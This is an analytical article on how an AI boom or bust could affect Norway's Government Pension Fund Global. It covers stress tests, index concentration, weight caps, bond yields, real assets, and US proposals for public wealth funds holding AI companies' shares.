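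The managers have also taken slightly less market risk than the benchmark over the past five years. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Review of Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* describes this as part of managing the fund's overall risk. In the first half of 2026, holding fewer shares and more bonds than the benchmark lowered the fund's relative return by 0.14 points. The fund still beat its benchmark by 0.22 points, partly because its technology and telecommunications investments did better than the index.

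### What a disappointing AI boom would cost

Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, asked Norwegians in August to prepare for a large loss. In *The Finance Speech*, Tangen (2026) imagined a repeat of the crash that began in 1929, in which shares lose at least 80 percent of their value. The fund would lose more than 12,000 billion kroner and be left with less than 10,000 billion, about what it was worth in 2019.

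Norges Bank Investment Management also publishes yearly stress tests, which estimate how much the fund would lose in bad but plausible scenarios. For each scenario, it assumes changes in dividends, interest rates and the extra return that investors demand on shares, then calculates what the fund's holdings would be worth. The 2024 and 2025 tests both include an "AI correction".

| | 2024 scenario | 2025 scenario |
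|---|---|---|
| Shares | −29% | −53% |
| Bonds | +9% | +10% |
| Property and energy infrastructure | −7% | −16% |
| Whole fund | −18% | −35% |
| Loss in billions of kroner | 3,550 | 7,439 |

In the 2024 edition of Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, AI investments fail to make a profit because of regulation, technical setbacks or shortages. Investors return to their pre-boom growth forecasts, and the loss plays out over up to five years. In the 2025 edition, AI spending fails to make the economy more productive. The crash then spreads to the rest of the market, because people who have lost money spend less and companies find it harder to borrow. Central banks respond by cutting interest rates, so bonds gain.

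Norges Bank's September letter gives the two results together and says that concentration had increased between them. If the 2024 price changes hit the fund as it stood at the end of 2025, it would still lose 18 percent, so its mix of shares and bonds explains none of the difference between the results. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support the conclusion that concentration nearly doubled the danger in a year, though the letter could easily give that impression.

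Greater concentration could also make the share market as a whole fall further. But if only AI companies fell, and by the same percentage in both years, their weight in the index would have to have risen by more than 80 percent in a year to turn a 29 percent loss on shares into a 53 percent loss. It rose far less than that, so most of the difference must come from the assumption that the crash spreads. DW's article still quoted the 18 percent figure in August 2026, five days after the fund's half-year presentation had used 35 percent.

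The bank also estimates how past crises would affect today's portfolio. In a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, the fund would lose 29.8 percent, the largest loss among the 15 episodes the bank tests. It would lose 8.9 percent in a repeat of the dot-com crash from September 2000 to March 2001, and 12.5 percent in a repeat of January to September 2002. The 2025 AI scenario is therefore harsher than anything the fund has been through.

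A long-term investor should care about how much of such a loss is permanent. Take a share that pays 4 a year forever. If investors want a return of 5 percent, they will pay 80 for it. If they become nervous and want 8 percent, the price drops to 50, but the share still pays 4, and the owner can earn the loss back by waiting. If the company's profits fall and it pays only 2.5 a year, the price also drops to 50 even though investors still want 5 percent, and waiting doesn't recover the loss. Norges Bank considers permanent loss the most important risk for the fund. Both AI scenarios combine lower payments with more nervous investors, so part of the loss would be permanent.

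The return from rebalancing would differ in these two cases. After the 2025 scenario, a fund that started with 70 in shares and 30 in bonds would have about 33 in each. To get back to 70 percent shares, it would have to sell about 40 percent of its bonds and buy shares that had just lost half their value. This would pay off well if investors had only become nervous. If the profits were gone for good, the fund would buy at a fair price and earn an ordinary return. In either case, ministers would have to defend the purchases during a crisis.

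None of the scenarios for 2024 or 2025 covers a future in which AI succeeds but still harms the fund, for example by raising interest rates or ruining companies that rely on office workers. The bank designs the tests to measure losses in the portfolio, and they do that well, but they leave out the effect on citizens' wages, which is the other way AI could hurt the people who own the fund.

### How concentrated the index is

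Norges Bank uses three measures of concentration. The simplest is the ten largest companies' share of the index's value. The second is their share of its risk, which also depends on how strongly each company moves with the market. A company that makes up 5 percent of the index and typically moves twice as much as the index contributes 10 percent of the risk.

The last is the effective number of companies, which is

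1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²),

where each w is one company's weight in the index. If ten companies each have a weight of 10 percent, the squares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. Now imagine an index in which ten large companies have 2.5 percent each and 7,000 small ones share the remaining 75 percent equally. Its effective number is about 158, so it is as concentrated as an index of 158 equal companies. If the ten large companies grew to 5 percent each, the effective number would fall to about 40, even though the index still contained 7,010 companies.

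Concentration has increased in recent years on all three measures. Norges Bank traces this to faster growth in the United States, the growing weight of technology, and global markets that help dominant companies win customers. Profits have also become more concentrated, but they are less concentrated than market values. Investors are therefore paying for growth they expect from American companies later, and this part of the price would disappear if the growth didn't come.

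Norges Bank cites Pastor and colleagues (2026) and Bye, Soerlie Kvaerner and Werker (2026) for concentration similar to today's in the world market in the 1980s and around 2000, and in the American market until the 1960s. In Digi.no's *Tangen*, the fund's chief executive says one problem could now hurt many of the companies at once, whereas each used to have its own risks. In its letter, Norges Bank lists some of these shared risks, including the return on AI data centres, American technology regulation and access to advanced chips.

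The effective number can't show this because it doesn't account for what companies have in common. If each of the ten large companies in the example split in two, the effective number would rise from 158 to about 312, but the index would depend on AI as much as before.

### Returns after concentrated periods

Norges Bank studied the American share market from July 1926 to March 2026 to see whether concentration predicts poor returns. It counted the market as concentrated in any month when the largest tenth of companies made up more of the market's value than in the median month. It then calculated how much more shares returned than a risk-free investment over the following ten years.

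| Yearly return above the risk-free rate over the next ten years | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1926, low concentration | 6.5% | −5.3% | 16.4% |
| Since 1926, high concentration | 7.6% | −6.1% | 18.4% |
| Last 50 years, low concentration | 7.6% | 2.6% | 14.9% |
| Last 50 years, high concentration | 7.4% | −5.5% | 16.6% |

Concentrated markets did better on average over the whole century and slightly worse over the last 50 years. The bank says the differences are modest and that it's hard to draw conclusions from them. It is right, and the evidence is even weaker than it looks in the table, because the bank calculated a ten-year return starting from each month, so neighbouring results share nearly all their data. There are only about ten separate ten-year periods in the century, and five in the last 50 years.

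The worst outcomes differ much more than the averages. In the last 50 years, shares finished the worst decade after low concentration about 29 percent ahead of the risk-free investment, and the worst decade after high concentration about 43 percent behind it. That second decade almost certainly began near the peak of the dot-com boom. Concentration also peaked in the late 1960s, and the bank notes that around ten years of weak returns followed both peaks. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are the closest thing to a precedent for the current boom, and averaging them with mildly concentrated months obscures the weak returns that followed.

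The measure also fits the problem poorly, because the largest tenth of American companies contains more than a hundred firms in many industries, while today's concern is a handful of companies that depend on one technology. No period since 1926 includes transformative AI, so the history can't show what would happen if the companies at the top of the index turned out to be worth their prices or much more.

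### Caps on companies and sectors

The ministry could reduce concentration by capping each company's weight and spreading the excess over the others. Norges Bank tested how this would have affected a world share index between January 1994 and June 2026.

| Maximum weight | Yearly return | Volatility | Average number of companies capped | Average weight moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.80% | 15.36% | | |
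| 3% | 8.82% | 15.36% | 0 | 0.23% |
| 2% | 8.79% | 15.35% | 1 | 0.71% |
| 1% | 8.71% | 15.34% | 3 | 2.22% |
| 0.5% | 8.68% | 15.40% | 17 | 5.38% |
| 0.25% | 8.67% | 15.61% | 63 | 12.18% |

The bank concludes that lower caps have consistently produced lower returns. This holds for every cap in the table except the 3 percent one, which did slightly better than no cap. But the differences are very small. At these rates, 100 invested in 1994 would have grown to about 1,550 without a cap and about 1,490 with the strictest one, a gap of 4 percent after more than 32 years. The strictest cap also made the index more volatile, probably because it moved money into smaller companies, whose share prices vary more.

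The bigger problem is that the looser caps hardly ever applied. The 3 percent cap moved an average of 0.23 percent of the index, so its result is almost no help in predicting what such a cap would do now. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft each made up more than 3 percent of the fund's share portfolio.

The test period also favours the uncapped index, because the biggest companies did especially well for much of it. In his August speech, Tangen said that the past 30 years had been abnormally good for investors and put the fund's share returns down largely to luck. In 2010 the fund had expected shares to return 7 percent a year, and over the following 15 years they returned 11 percent in dollars.

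Norges Bank also argues, citing Pastor and colleagues, that a cap might cut the fund's stake in the companies with the best prospects, because market weights reflect what all investors together think companies are worth. It adds that there is no objective way to decide how much concentration is too much, and that caps make the index more complicated and add trading costs, which rise as the cap gets lower. The ministry rejected caps on individual emerging markets for similar reasons in 2021.

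The bank's best arguments are that caps fit AI badly. A cap on the technology sector would miss companies elsewhere whose share prices depend on AI, such as Amazon, which FTSE Russell classes as a consumer company. A company cap applies to a legal entity, so if a company at the limit split in two, the fund could own more of the two parts together than it had owned of the whole.

The bank also doesn't want its managers to reduce concentration by using their limited freedom to deviate from the benchmark. They are supposed to use that freedom to earn more than the benchmark, and reducing concentration has no clear connection to that goal. If they used it for both, the ministry would find it hard to judge their investing skill.

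These arguments show that caps are a clumsy tool, but the concentration could still be harmful, and the bank doesn't claim otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that the ten largest companies each make up 2.2 percent of the index, or 22 percent together, and a 1 percent cap reduces their combined share to 10 percent. If the ten companies fall by 60 percent and the others by 20 percent, the index loses 28.8 percent without the cap and 24 percent with it. If the ten companies double and the others stay flat, the index gains 22 percent without the cap and 10 percent with it.

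The cap saves the fund about 5 points in the bust but lowers its return by 12 in the boom. If AI also takes people's wages in the boom, the cap removes much of the insurance that makes AI shares useful to a public fund. This is a better reason to reject caps than the small differences in the bank's historical test, though the bank doesn't mention it.

### Should Norway accept the concentration?

Norges Bank concludes that the fund has to accept the risk as part of owning a market-weighted index. It advises against caps on countries, sectors or companies "at this time" and suggests considering more unlisted assets instead.

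The benchmark already departs from market weights, which weakens the argument for following them. The ministry gives North America less than its market weight and excludes oil and gas producers. It could lower American concentration further by lowering the North American factor, without having to define an AI company. But this would also cut the fund's stake in thousands of American companies that have little to do with AI, and it wouldn't reduce the fund's holdings in Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC, which together earned it 386 billion kroner in the first half of 2026.

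The fund's Expert Council, an advisory panel, took a somewhat different view in January 2026. According to Norges Bank, the council thought sector concentration might get less attention under Norway's system than at funds whose managers regularly shift money between markets. It wanted concentration to be a priority in the fund's risk management. But it also noted that concentration in a few large companies doesn't always reduce diversification, since the leading technology companies sell many products in many countries.

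The council is right that nobody has the job of deciding each year whether the fund has too much AI stock, because the ministry rarely changes the benchmark it sets and the managers must stay close to it. Its point about diversified companies is less convincing for this risk. Alphabet earns money from search, video and cloud computing, but a collapse in AI spending would hurt its cloud business and its share price at the same time as it hurt the chip makers.

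The bank doesn't consider what Norwegians own outside the fund, and neither does the council's advice as the bank reports it. This wealth matters a great deal under the rule for a single basket of AI shares. Assume it is twice the value of the fund, with the same guesses for risk as before. The fund should then hold 4 percent in AI shares if AI helps the outside wealth and the shares have an expected premium of 2 percent, but 68 percent if AI harms that wealth and the premium is 4 percent. The fund now holds 23 percent in technology companies, which is well inside that range. Market weights are therefore a defensible choice for a country that doesn't know which case it is in, but nobody has shown that they are the right choice for Norway.

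If the ministry mainly wants to limit how much the fund could lose, holding fewer shares of every kind is simpler than caps. With the price changes in the 2025 AI scenario, a fund with 70 percent in shares and 30 percent in bonds would lose about 34 percent, and one with 60 percent in shares would lose about 28 percent. In the hypothetical bust above, the 1 percent cap would save a fund with 70 percent in shares only about 3 points. But if shares return 4 points a year more than bonds, moving a tenth of the fund into bonds costs 0.4 percent a year. Holding fewer shares also protects the fund only if bonds hold their value when shares fall. The bank assumes that they would in an AI correction, but in the other three scenarios it tested for 2025, bonds lose value along with shares. Both fell in the first nine months of 2022, when interest rates rose quickly, and a repeat would cost today's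 portfolio 21.5 percent of the value of its shares and 14.4 percent of the value of its bonds.

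## Bonds and real assets when growth speeds up

A savings fund holds bonds so that part of its money keeps its value when shares fall. That worked in 2008, when investors rushed into government debt and interest rates dropped. But if transformative AI speeds up growth, interest rates may rise and stay high for years, and bonds would lose value even if shares never crashed.

### How growth affects interest rates

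Suppose someone consumes c this year and expects their consumption to grow at rate x, to c × (1 + x) next year. As in Chen's model, an extra unit is worth c^(−g) to them, where g is their risk aversion. The unit is worth less the more they consume, and its value falls faster when g is higher. People are also impatient, so a unit next year counts for only 1/(1 + d) as much as one today.

If this person lends one unit at a real interest rate r, meaning the rate after inflation, they get back 1 + r units next year. Lending is just worthwhile when the loss today equals the gain next year:

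c^(−g) = (1 + r) × (c × (1 + x))^(−g) / (1 + d).

Cancelling c gives 1 + r = (1 + d) × (1 + x)^g, which for small rates is very nearly

r = d + g·x.

With d = 1 percent and g = 1, an increase in growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the real rate from 3 to 11 percent. With g = 2, the same increase raises the rate from 5 to about 21 percent. These figures illustrate Korinek's point that people save less when they expect to be richer.

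A risk of extinction also raises real interest rates, because people are less willing to save for a future they may not live to see. A 1 percent yearly risk adds about one percentage point to the discount rate, d. High real rates would therefore not necessarily mean that investors expect AI to go well.

### What a rise in rates does to a bond fund

Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. A bond fund with a duration of 7 loses about 7 percent when yields rise by one percentage point. The rule of multiplying duration by the rise in yields overstates the loss when the rise is large. A bond that pays 100 in seven years costs 81 at a yield of 3 percent and 67 at 6 percent, a fall of 18 percent, compared with 21 percent under the rule. At 11 percent it costs 48, a fall of 41 percent from 81, compared with 56 percent under the rule.

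A fund that can wait recovers its bond losses if yields rose because real rates did. Suppose a fund puts 100 into seven-year bonds at 3 percent, and yields then jump to 11 percent and stay there. The bonds fall in value to 59, but the fund now earns 11 percent a year. After seven years it has as much as it would have had at 3 percent, and after 20 years it has 478 instead of 181. If yields rose only because of inflation, the fund would still catch up in nominal terms, but its money would buy less.

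A savings fund with a horizon of decades should therefore worry less about higher real rates than a saver close to retirement. The danger is having to sell bonds during those first seven years to pay for public services or to buy shares after a crash. The fund's owners would also fall behind the rest of the economy, which nearly doubles in seven years at 10 percent annual growth.

### The dispute over AI and interest rates

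The best-known case for higher rates is *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). It defines transformative AI that goes well as growth above 30 percent a year. With d = 1 percent and g = 1, growth of 30 percent would mean a real rate of 31 percent. Since investors look ahead, long-term rates should rise before the technology arrives. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so either transformative AI was far away or markets were badly wrong.

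In data from inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts for 89 countries, an extra point of expected growth went with about half a point on the real interest rate, on average. At that ratio, growth of 10 percent instead of 2 would add about four points to the real rate, half as much as the formula gives with g = 1.

Extending this result to transformative AI is a big leap. To avoid outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so their data provide little evidence about a jump of eight points. Changes in expected growth also explained only 1 to 10 percent of the changes in real rates.

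*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reaches an even stronger conclusion through a different mechanism. In its model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and each household gets a share of the AI's income in proportion to the capital it owns that day. Households therefore compete to save beforehand. Because bonds don't bring a share of the AI's income, they have to pay much more interest to attract buyers. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

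The formula has a weak spot, though, which is that it assumes people know how fast their consumption will grow. If v is the variance of that growth, the rate becomes roughly

r = d + g·x − (g²/2)·v.

If the risk-aversion coefficient g is 4, certain growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 9 percent. Growth that averages 10 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points gives the same rate, because investors' caution about the uncertainty cancels the boom's whole effect on the rate.

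The safe rate also depends on whose consumption grows. If the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose their wages and therefore consume 1 percent less each year, the formula with d = 1 percent and g = 1 gives a real rate of zero, however fast the economy grows. A later paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy of unequal households. When growth rises from 2 to 11 percent in that model, the safe rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. The same economist has predicted both very high and very low rates, depending on how households respond to the threat of losing their wages.

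In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), interest rates rise at first and fall later. They fall because AI moves income to owners of capital, who save a larger share of it as they get richer. The long-run interest rate is d/(1 + h·W), where W is the owners' wealth, h is how much they value wealth for its own sake, and d is the rate when h·W is zero. If d is 6 percent and h·W is 1, the rate is 3 percent. If wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 2 percent.

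The economy reaches the lower interest rate only if investors first become too optimistic about AI, which sets off an investment boom and pushes rates up. If they realise their mistake after companies have built enough data centres, prices fall but the capital remains, and rates settle at the lower level. If they realise it too early, the economy returns to where it began. An investor who held long bonds throughout would lose at first and gain later.

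Central bankers are split too (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, allowing lower rates. *What next for r* (2025), a Brookings paper, argues instead that AI investment and government borrowing could push rates up.

Most of these arguments imply that interest rates would rise while companies are still borrowing and building. Maresca's later model is the main exception, and it rests on the quite plausible assumption that frightened households buy safe assets. A fund should therefore prepare for losses on bonds without assuming they are certain.

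### What bond yields have done so far

US bond yields fell around the 30 AI releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so the real rate seems to have dropped along with expected inflation.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Andrews and Farboodi looked at 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance alone would have produced such large falls in yields about 4 percent of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 percent. Yields also didn't rise around the 13 releases that made forecasters push back their date for general AI, which makes the pattern harder to interpret, though those releases may still have been good news about other AI abilities.

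They also calculated that, in a model close to r = d + g·x with g = 2, the falls would mean the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year. Over all 30 releases, investors would have cut their growth forecasts by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when they were paying record prices for AI shares. The falls could instead mean that investors saw a lower risk of extinction, but it would be odd if faster AI progress had reassured them. It's more likely that worried workers or rich savers were buying bonds.

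Little direct evidence supports the idea, discussed in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that AI makes US government debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the AI releases.

PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* calculates that yields would have risen by two percentage points over its sample if the days of AI releases were left out. PIMCO sells bond funds, and leaving out days when yields fell always makes the remaining rise look larger. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points, which would raise the value of a fund with a duration of 7 by about 0.7 percent.

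Yields rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, when Norway's fund lost 3.5 percent on its bonds. The fund's bond index has a duration of six to seven years and would have earned about 1 percent in interest over the quarter, so yields must have risen by around 0.7 percentage points. That rise is several times the average fall in yields around a release.

Neither episode shows what would happen if growth sped up sharply. The falls in yields came from a few dozen dates and reflect investors' hopes or fears, not the effect of faster growth itself on rates. The rise in 2026 could have come from expectations of growth, inflation or heavier government borrowing. Comparing ordinary with inflation-linked bonds would separate inflation from the other two, but it would not separate growth from borrowing, because both raise real rates.

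### Norway's plan for its bonds

In its February request, the finance ministry also asked Norges Bank about the fund's bonds. The bank replied in a separate letter of 1 September, *The Government Pension Fund Global* (2026). It thinks the three roles the ministry has given bonds are still right. These are to make the fund's value steadier, to provide cash for buying shares after share prices fall, and to earn risk premiums, the extra returns on bonds that are riskier or harder to sell than government debt.

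Norges Bank wants to give more weight to the last of these. It recommends cutting government bonds from 70 to 50 percent of the bond index. Most of the freed share would go to mortgage-backed bonds from US housing agencies, which would make up 13 percent of the index, and to debt from public agencies and local authorities. The bank would also weight countries by the value of their bonds instead of by GDP. Together, these changes would reduce US government bonds from 34 to 22 percent of the index.

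The bank's main evidence is that the type of bond has mattered little in normal times. Between 1995 and 2025, a portfolio with 70 percent in shares had a volatility of 10.7 to 11.5 percent whichever bonds made up the rest, compared with 15.3 percent for shares alone. The type mattered more in crises, when government bonds had a correlation of −0.34 with shares and corporate bonds had one of +0.42.

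But Norges Bank counts only three crises: the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Central banks cut rates in all of them. Norges Bank leaves out 2022, when rates rose quickly and shares and bonds fell together, and a surge in growth could look more like 2022 than 2008. It concedes that government bonds might not help in a government debt crisis.

To see whether the fund could still buy shares after a crash, the bank simulated 2,000 fifty-year histories by drawing months at random from American returns since 1973. Under the proposal, government bonds would make up 15 percent of the fund. The largest bond sale in each history averaged 5.5 percent of the fund, and it exceeded 10.7 percent in one history out of twenty. In histories where the fund lost about 35 percent, as in the bank's "AI correction" scenario, these sales averaged 6.5 percent.

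These sales are spread over months, and the bank's figures subtract the money from maturing bonds. If the scenario's price changes all happened at once, the fund would have to sell about 40 percent of its bonds, as calculated earlier. Under the proposal, half of its bonds would be government bonds, compared with 70 percent today. That would still be enough to cover the sales, but the margin is thinner than in the bank's figures.

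Mortgage bonds could also be a poor choice if AI raises interest rates. American homeowners can repay their loans early without a penalty, so they refinance when rates fall and keep their cheap loans when rates rise. Bondholders therefore get their money back when it can earn little elsewhere, and have to wait for it when it could earn a lot. Norges Bank estimates that investors earned 2.3 percent a year for taking this risk between 1995 and 2025, though the premium has shrunk in the past decade.

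The letter also recommends continuing to let the market set duration. Falling yields lengthen the duration of every bond, however. In Britain, the average maturity of government debt barely changed over two decades, but the duration of the index rose substantially until 2020 and then dropped sharply after 2022 as yields rose. An index that follows the market is therefore most exposed when yields are lowest and have the most room to rise. The bank replies that the fund has no fixed payments to match, and that long bonds have done better than short ones in recessions. A group of experts will report on the fund's purpose and tolerance for risk by 25 January 2027, and its conclusions could change what duration the fund needs.

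### Long, short and inflation-linked bonds

The table applies the duration rule to three kinds of bonds. It shows only the change in price and leaves out interest.

| | Real rates rise 3 points | Expected inflation rises 3 points | Real rates fall 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonds, duration 7 | −21% | −21% | +14% |
| Inflation-linked bonds, duration 7 | −21% | 0% | +14% |
| Ordinary bonds, duration 1 | −3% | −3% | +2% |

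An inflation-linked bond's payments rise with consumer prices, so it protects a fund against inflation. It doesn't protect against faster growth, which lowers the bond's price by raising real interest rates. A fund that holds the bond to maturity still gets the promised purchasing power, which is useful to a state that knows what it will need to spend. These bonds would help if AI caused shortages of electricity or chips, or if governments let inflation erode their debts. If AI made most things cheaper instead, ordinary bonds would do better, since their payments wouldn't fall with prices.

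Norges Bank wants to keep inflation-linked bonds, but its other proposed changes would reduce them from 5.7 to 4.3 percent of the bond index. They would then make up about 1.3 percent of the whole fund, too little to give it much protection.

Short bonds are the best protection against higher real rates, because the fund can soon lend its money again at the new rate. They would also suit a country that is slow to adopt AI. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that AI growth elsewhere could raise interest rates in Europe even if Europe doesn't grow faster. If a government owes as much as a year's GDP and its interest rate rises by three percentage points, it eventually pays an extra 3 percent of GDP in interest every year, and a fund of the same size in short bonds would earn that much more.

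Short bonds gain very little when rates fall. This matters to a fund that owns a lot of AI shares, because its worst case is a crash in those shares, and central banks would probably respond to one by cutting rates. Long bonds lose money if AI succeeds and raises rates, but the fund's AI shares should then be doing well. If the bonds in Norway's fund fell 21 percent, the fund would lose about 6 percent of its value, and its technology shares would have to rise about 27 percent to make up for it. A fund with few AI shares would have little to offset such a loss, so it has more reason to hold short bonds.

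### Land, energy and infrastructure

Unlike a bond, a piece of land can earn more as the economy grows. If its rent grows at the same rate as consumption, x, for ever, its price is

rent / (r − x).

If land pays a rent of 1 and d = 1 percent, then with g = 1 its price is 1/(0.03 − 0.02) = 100 when growth is 2 percent and 1/(0.11 − 0.10) = 100 when growth is 10 percent. The land keeps its value when growth speeds up, and its price then rises 10 percent a year. With g = 2, the price drops from 33 to 9, and even at 10 percent a year it takes almost 14 years to recover. The same formula applies to a broad basket of shares whose profits grow with the economy, so shares and bonds could both fall when growth speeds up.

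If g is below 1, the price goes up straight away. Economists use values of g from about 0.5 to 5. The estimates by Chow and colleagues average about 0.5, which favours land, but the wide range is a reason to be wary of claims that real assets are safe.

Land could do much better than this if it stays scarce while labour and software become cheap. Machines can produce more software and more machines, but they can't add land in central London. In Korinek's account of farming economies, where land was the bottleneck, much of the income went to landowners. Chow and colleagues think land and commodity prices could soar if AI replaces labour but not land, though they stress that this is highly uncertain.

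Better transport or remote work could weaken demand for the most expensive places. Governments can also tax land more easily than almost anything else, since its owner can't move it abroad. Large funds often buy offices, whose tenants employ the people AI might replace. The argument for owning land applies better to farmland and housing sites, but a state fund that buys up homes or farms will meet strong opposition. Many citizens already have some of this protection because they own their homes, while renters stand to lose if land prices rise.

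Energy is more directly linked to AI, because data centres need huge amounts of electricity. If the supply of power limits how much AI people can use, power producers can charge more. Suppose a power station sells electricity at 60 and spends 20 on fuel. If the price rose to 80, its margin would rise from 40 to 60. But companies can build more power stations, and AI may help them do it faster and develop cheaper solar panels and batteries. If the extra supply cut the price to 45, the margin would fall to 25. Governments may also tax windfall profits, as several in Europe did in 2022.

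A fixed-price contract can also cancel the benefit of owning a real asset when growth speeds up. A wind farm that has agreed to sell its power at a fixed price for 15 years earns the same whether or not electricity becomes scarce. Like a bond, it gives a fund steady income but no protection against faster growth.

A lot of infrastructure also loses value when real rates rise. Suppose a water company earns a fixed amount a year, adjusted for inflation, for 30 years. When the real rate goes from 3 to 6 percent, the value of that income falls by 30 percent, compared with 21 percent for the bond fund. Toll roads and ports do better if traffic grows with the economy. All of these assets would lose value if AI disappointed. In the stress test of an AI correction in 2025, Norway's property and energy infrastructure lost 16 percent.

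Cheap robots would lower the cost of building roads, grids and power stations. That would limit the value of existing ones, because buyers won't pay much more for them than it costs to build replacements. The land underneath, permits and grid connections would stay valuable. But these are scarce partly because governments limit them, and a government that wants faster growth can make more available.

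## Funds that are paid in AI companies' shares

Several American proposals from 2026 would start a public wealth fund with shares that AI companies hand over. The state wouldn't need to raise taxes or borrow, but the fund would begin with shares in only a few companies in one industry, whereas a fund that starts with cash can buy a broad index, bonds and farmland on its first day. Someone would also have to decide how many of the shares to sell and how quickly.

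### What OpenAI, the White House and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI proposed its own version, a Public Wealth Fund, in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a collection of ideas that the company calls early and exploratory. The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI, including people who own no shares. AI companies would donate equity, and the returns would go straight to citizens. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), the fund would invest in companies that use AI as well as in developers, so OpenAI seems to have had some diversification in mind.

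Sam Altman had already offered the Trump administration a stake in 2025. Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake* describes his proposal as a cross between Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, the federal government's investment accounts for children. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported the terms under discussion. A 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* gives the range as 1 to 5 percent and reports that the terms were not final. Nobody had settled who would vote the shares, or how a government stake would fit with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and owns 26 percent of it.

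OpenAI wants other developers to match its gift. If Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta all gave 5 percent of their shares, the fund would start with about $800 billion, according to The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?*. OpenAI's gift would be about a twentieth of that, and most of the rest would come from companies that any index fund already owns.

President Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports little progress since then. Federal agencies have instead bought stakes in individual companies, in 30 deals worth $27 billion. In June Trump discussed voluntary stakes in AI companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours putting the shares in a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put them into Trump Accounts, according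 to *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026). Those accounts belong to individual children, so the shares in them wouldn't form a public wealth fund.

Anthropic has been more cautious. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the ideas for a future of dramatic job losses, but added that these weren't necessarily the company's own positions. Its June 2026 policy framework recommends investment accounts for all working-age Americans, funded partly with AI shares. The framework mentions wealth funds only as a possible policy if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that scenario. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill overstates the company's position by citing Anthropic as having proposed a wealth fund.

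### Senator Sanders's 50 percent levy

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants a compulsory scheme on a much larger scale. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* he argues that developers trained their models on everyone's writing, art and code without paying for it. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June, covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia, as well as OpenAI, would therefore owe the levy.

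Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of it. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more. The company would be worth the same as before, so each old share would lose half its value, whether its owner was American or foreign. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work, and the levy would apply only to the AI business. The bill would also bar firms in other industries from owning an AI company, so Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would apparently have to give up their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

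The levy would continue under the bill, although Sanders calls it one-time. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or staff, the Treasury would get an equal number. Suppose a company worth 100 raises 10 from new investors. The Treasury's matching shares would also be worth 10, and the existing shares would lose that much value. The Treasury would already own half of the company, so private owners would lose 5. Developers that raise tens of billions of dollars at a time would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

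The levy would have an advantage over a gift from today's leading companies because it would also apply to companies founded later, once their AI income passed the threshold. But founders and their backers would know that the state was going to take half, and some would build the company abroad or not at all.

A commission of seven people would run the fund, vote its shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders drew up, and the Senate would confirm them. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not require the commission to earn a good return or diversify.

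In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion at June prices and promises a 5 percent yearly payout, or just over $1,000 per person. That comes to $350 billion a year. The bill doesn't forbid the commission to sell shares, but no payout may require a sale, so the money would have to come mostly from dividends. Other shareholders would get the same dividends on their half of the shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Some of the most valuable developers were making losses when Sanders introduced the bill.

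According to Munis, Sanders answered this worry by saying Americans couldn't lose money on shares they hadn't paid for. His office also claims that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the shares lost value. Both points are misleading. Once the fund owns shares that it could sell for $7 trillion, a 50 percent fall costs citizens $3.5 trillion, however they got the shares.

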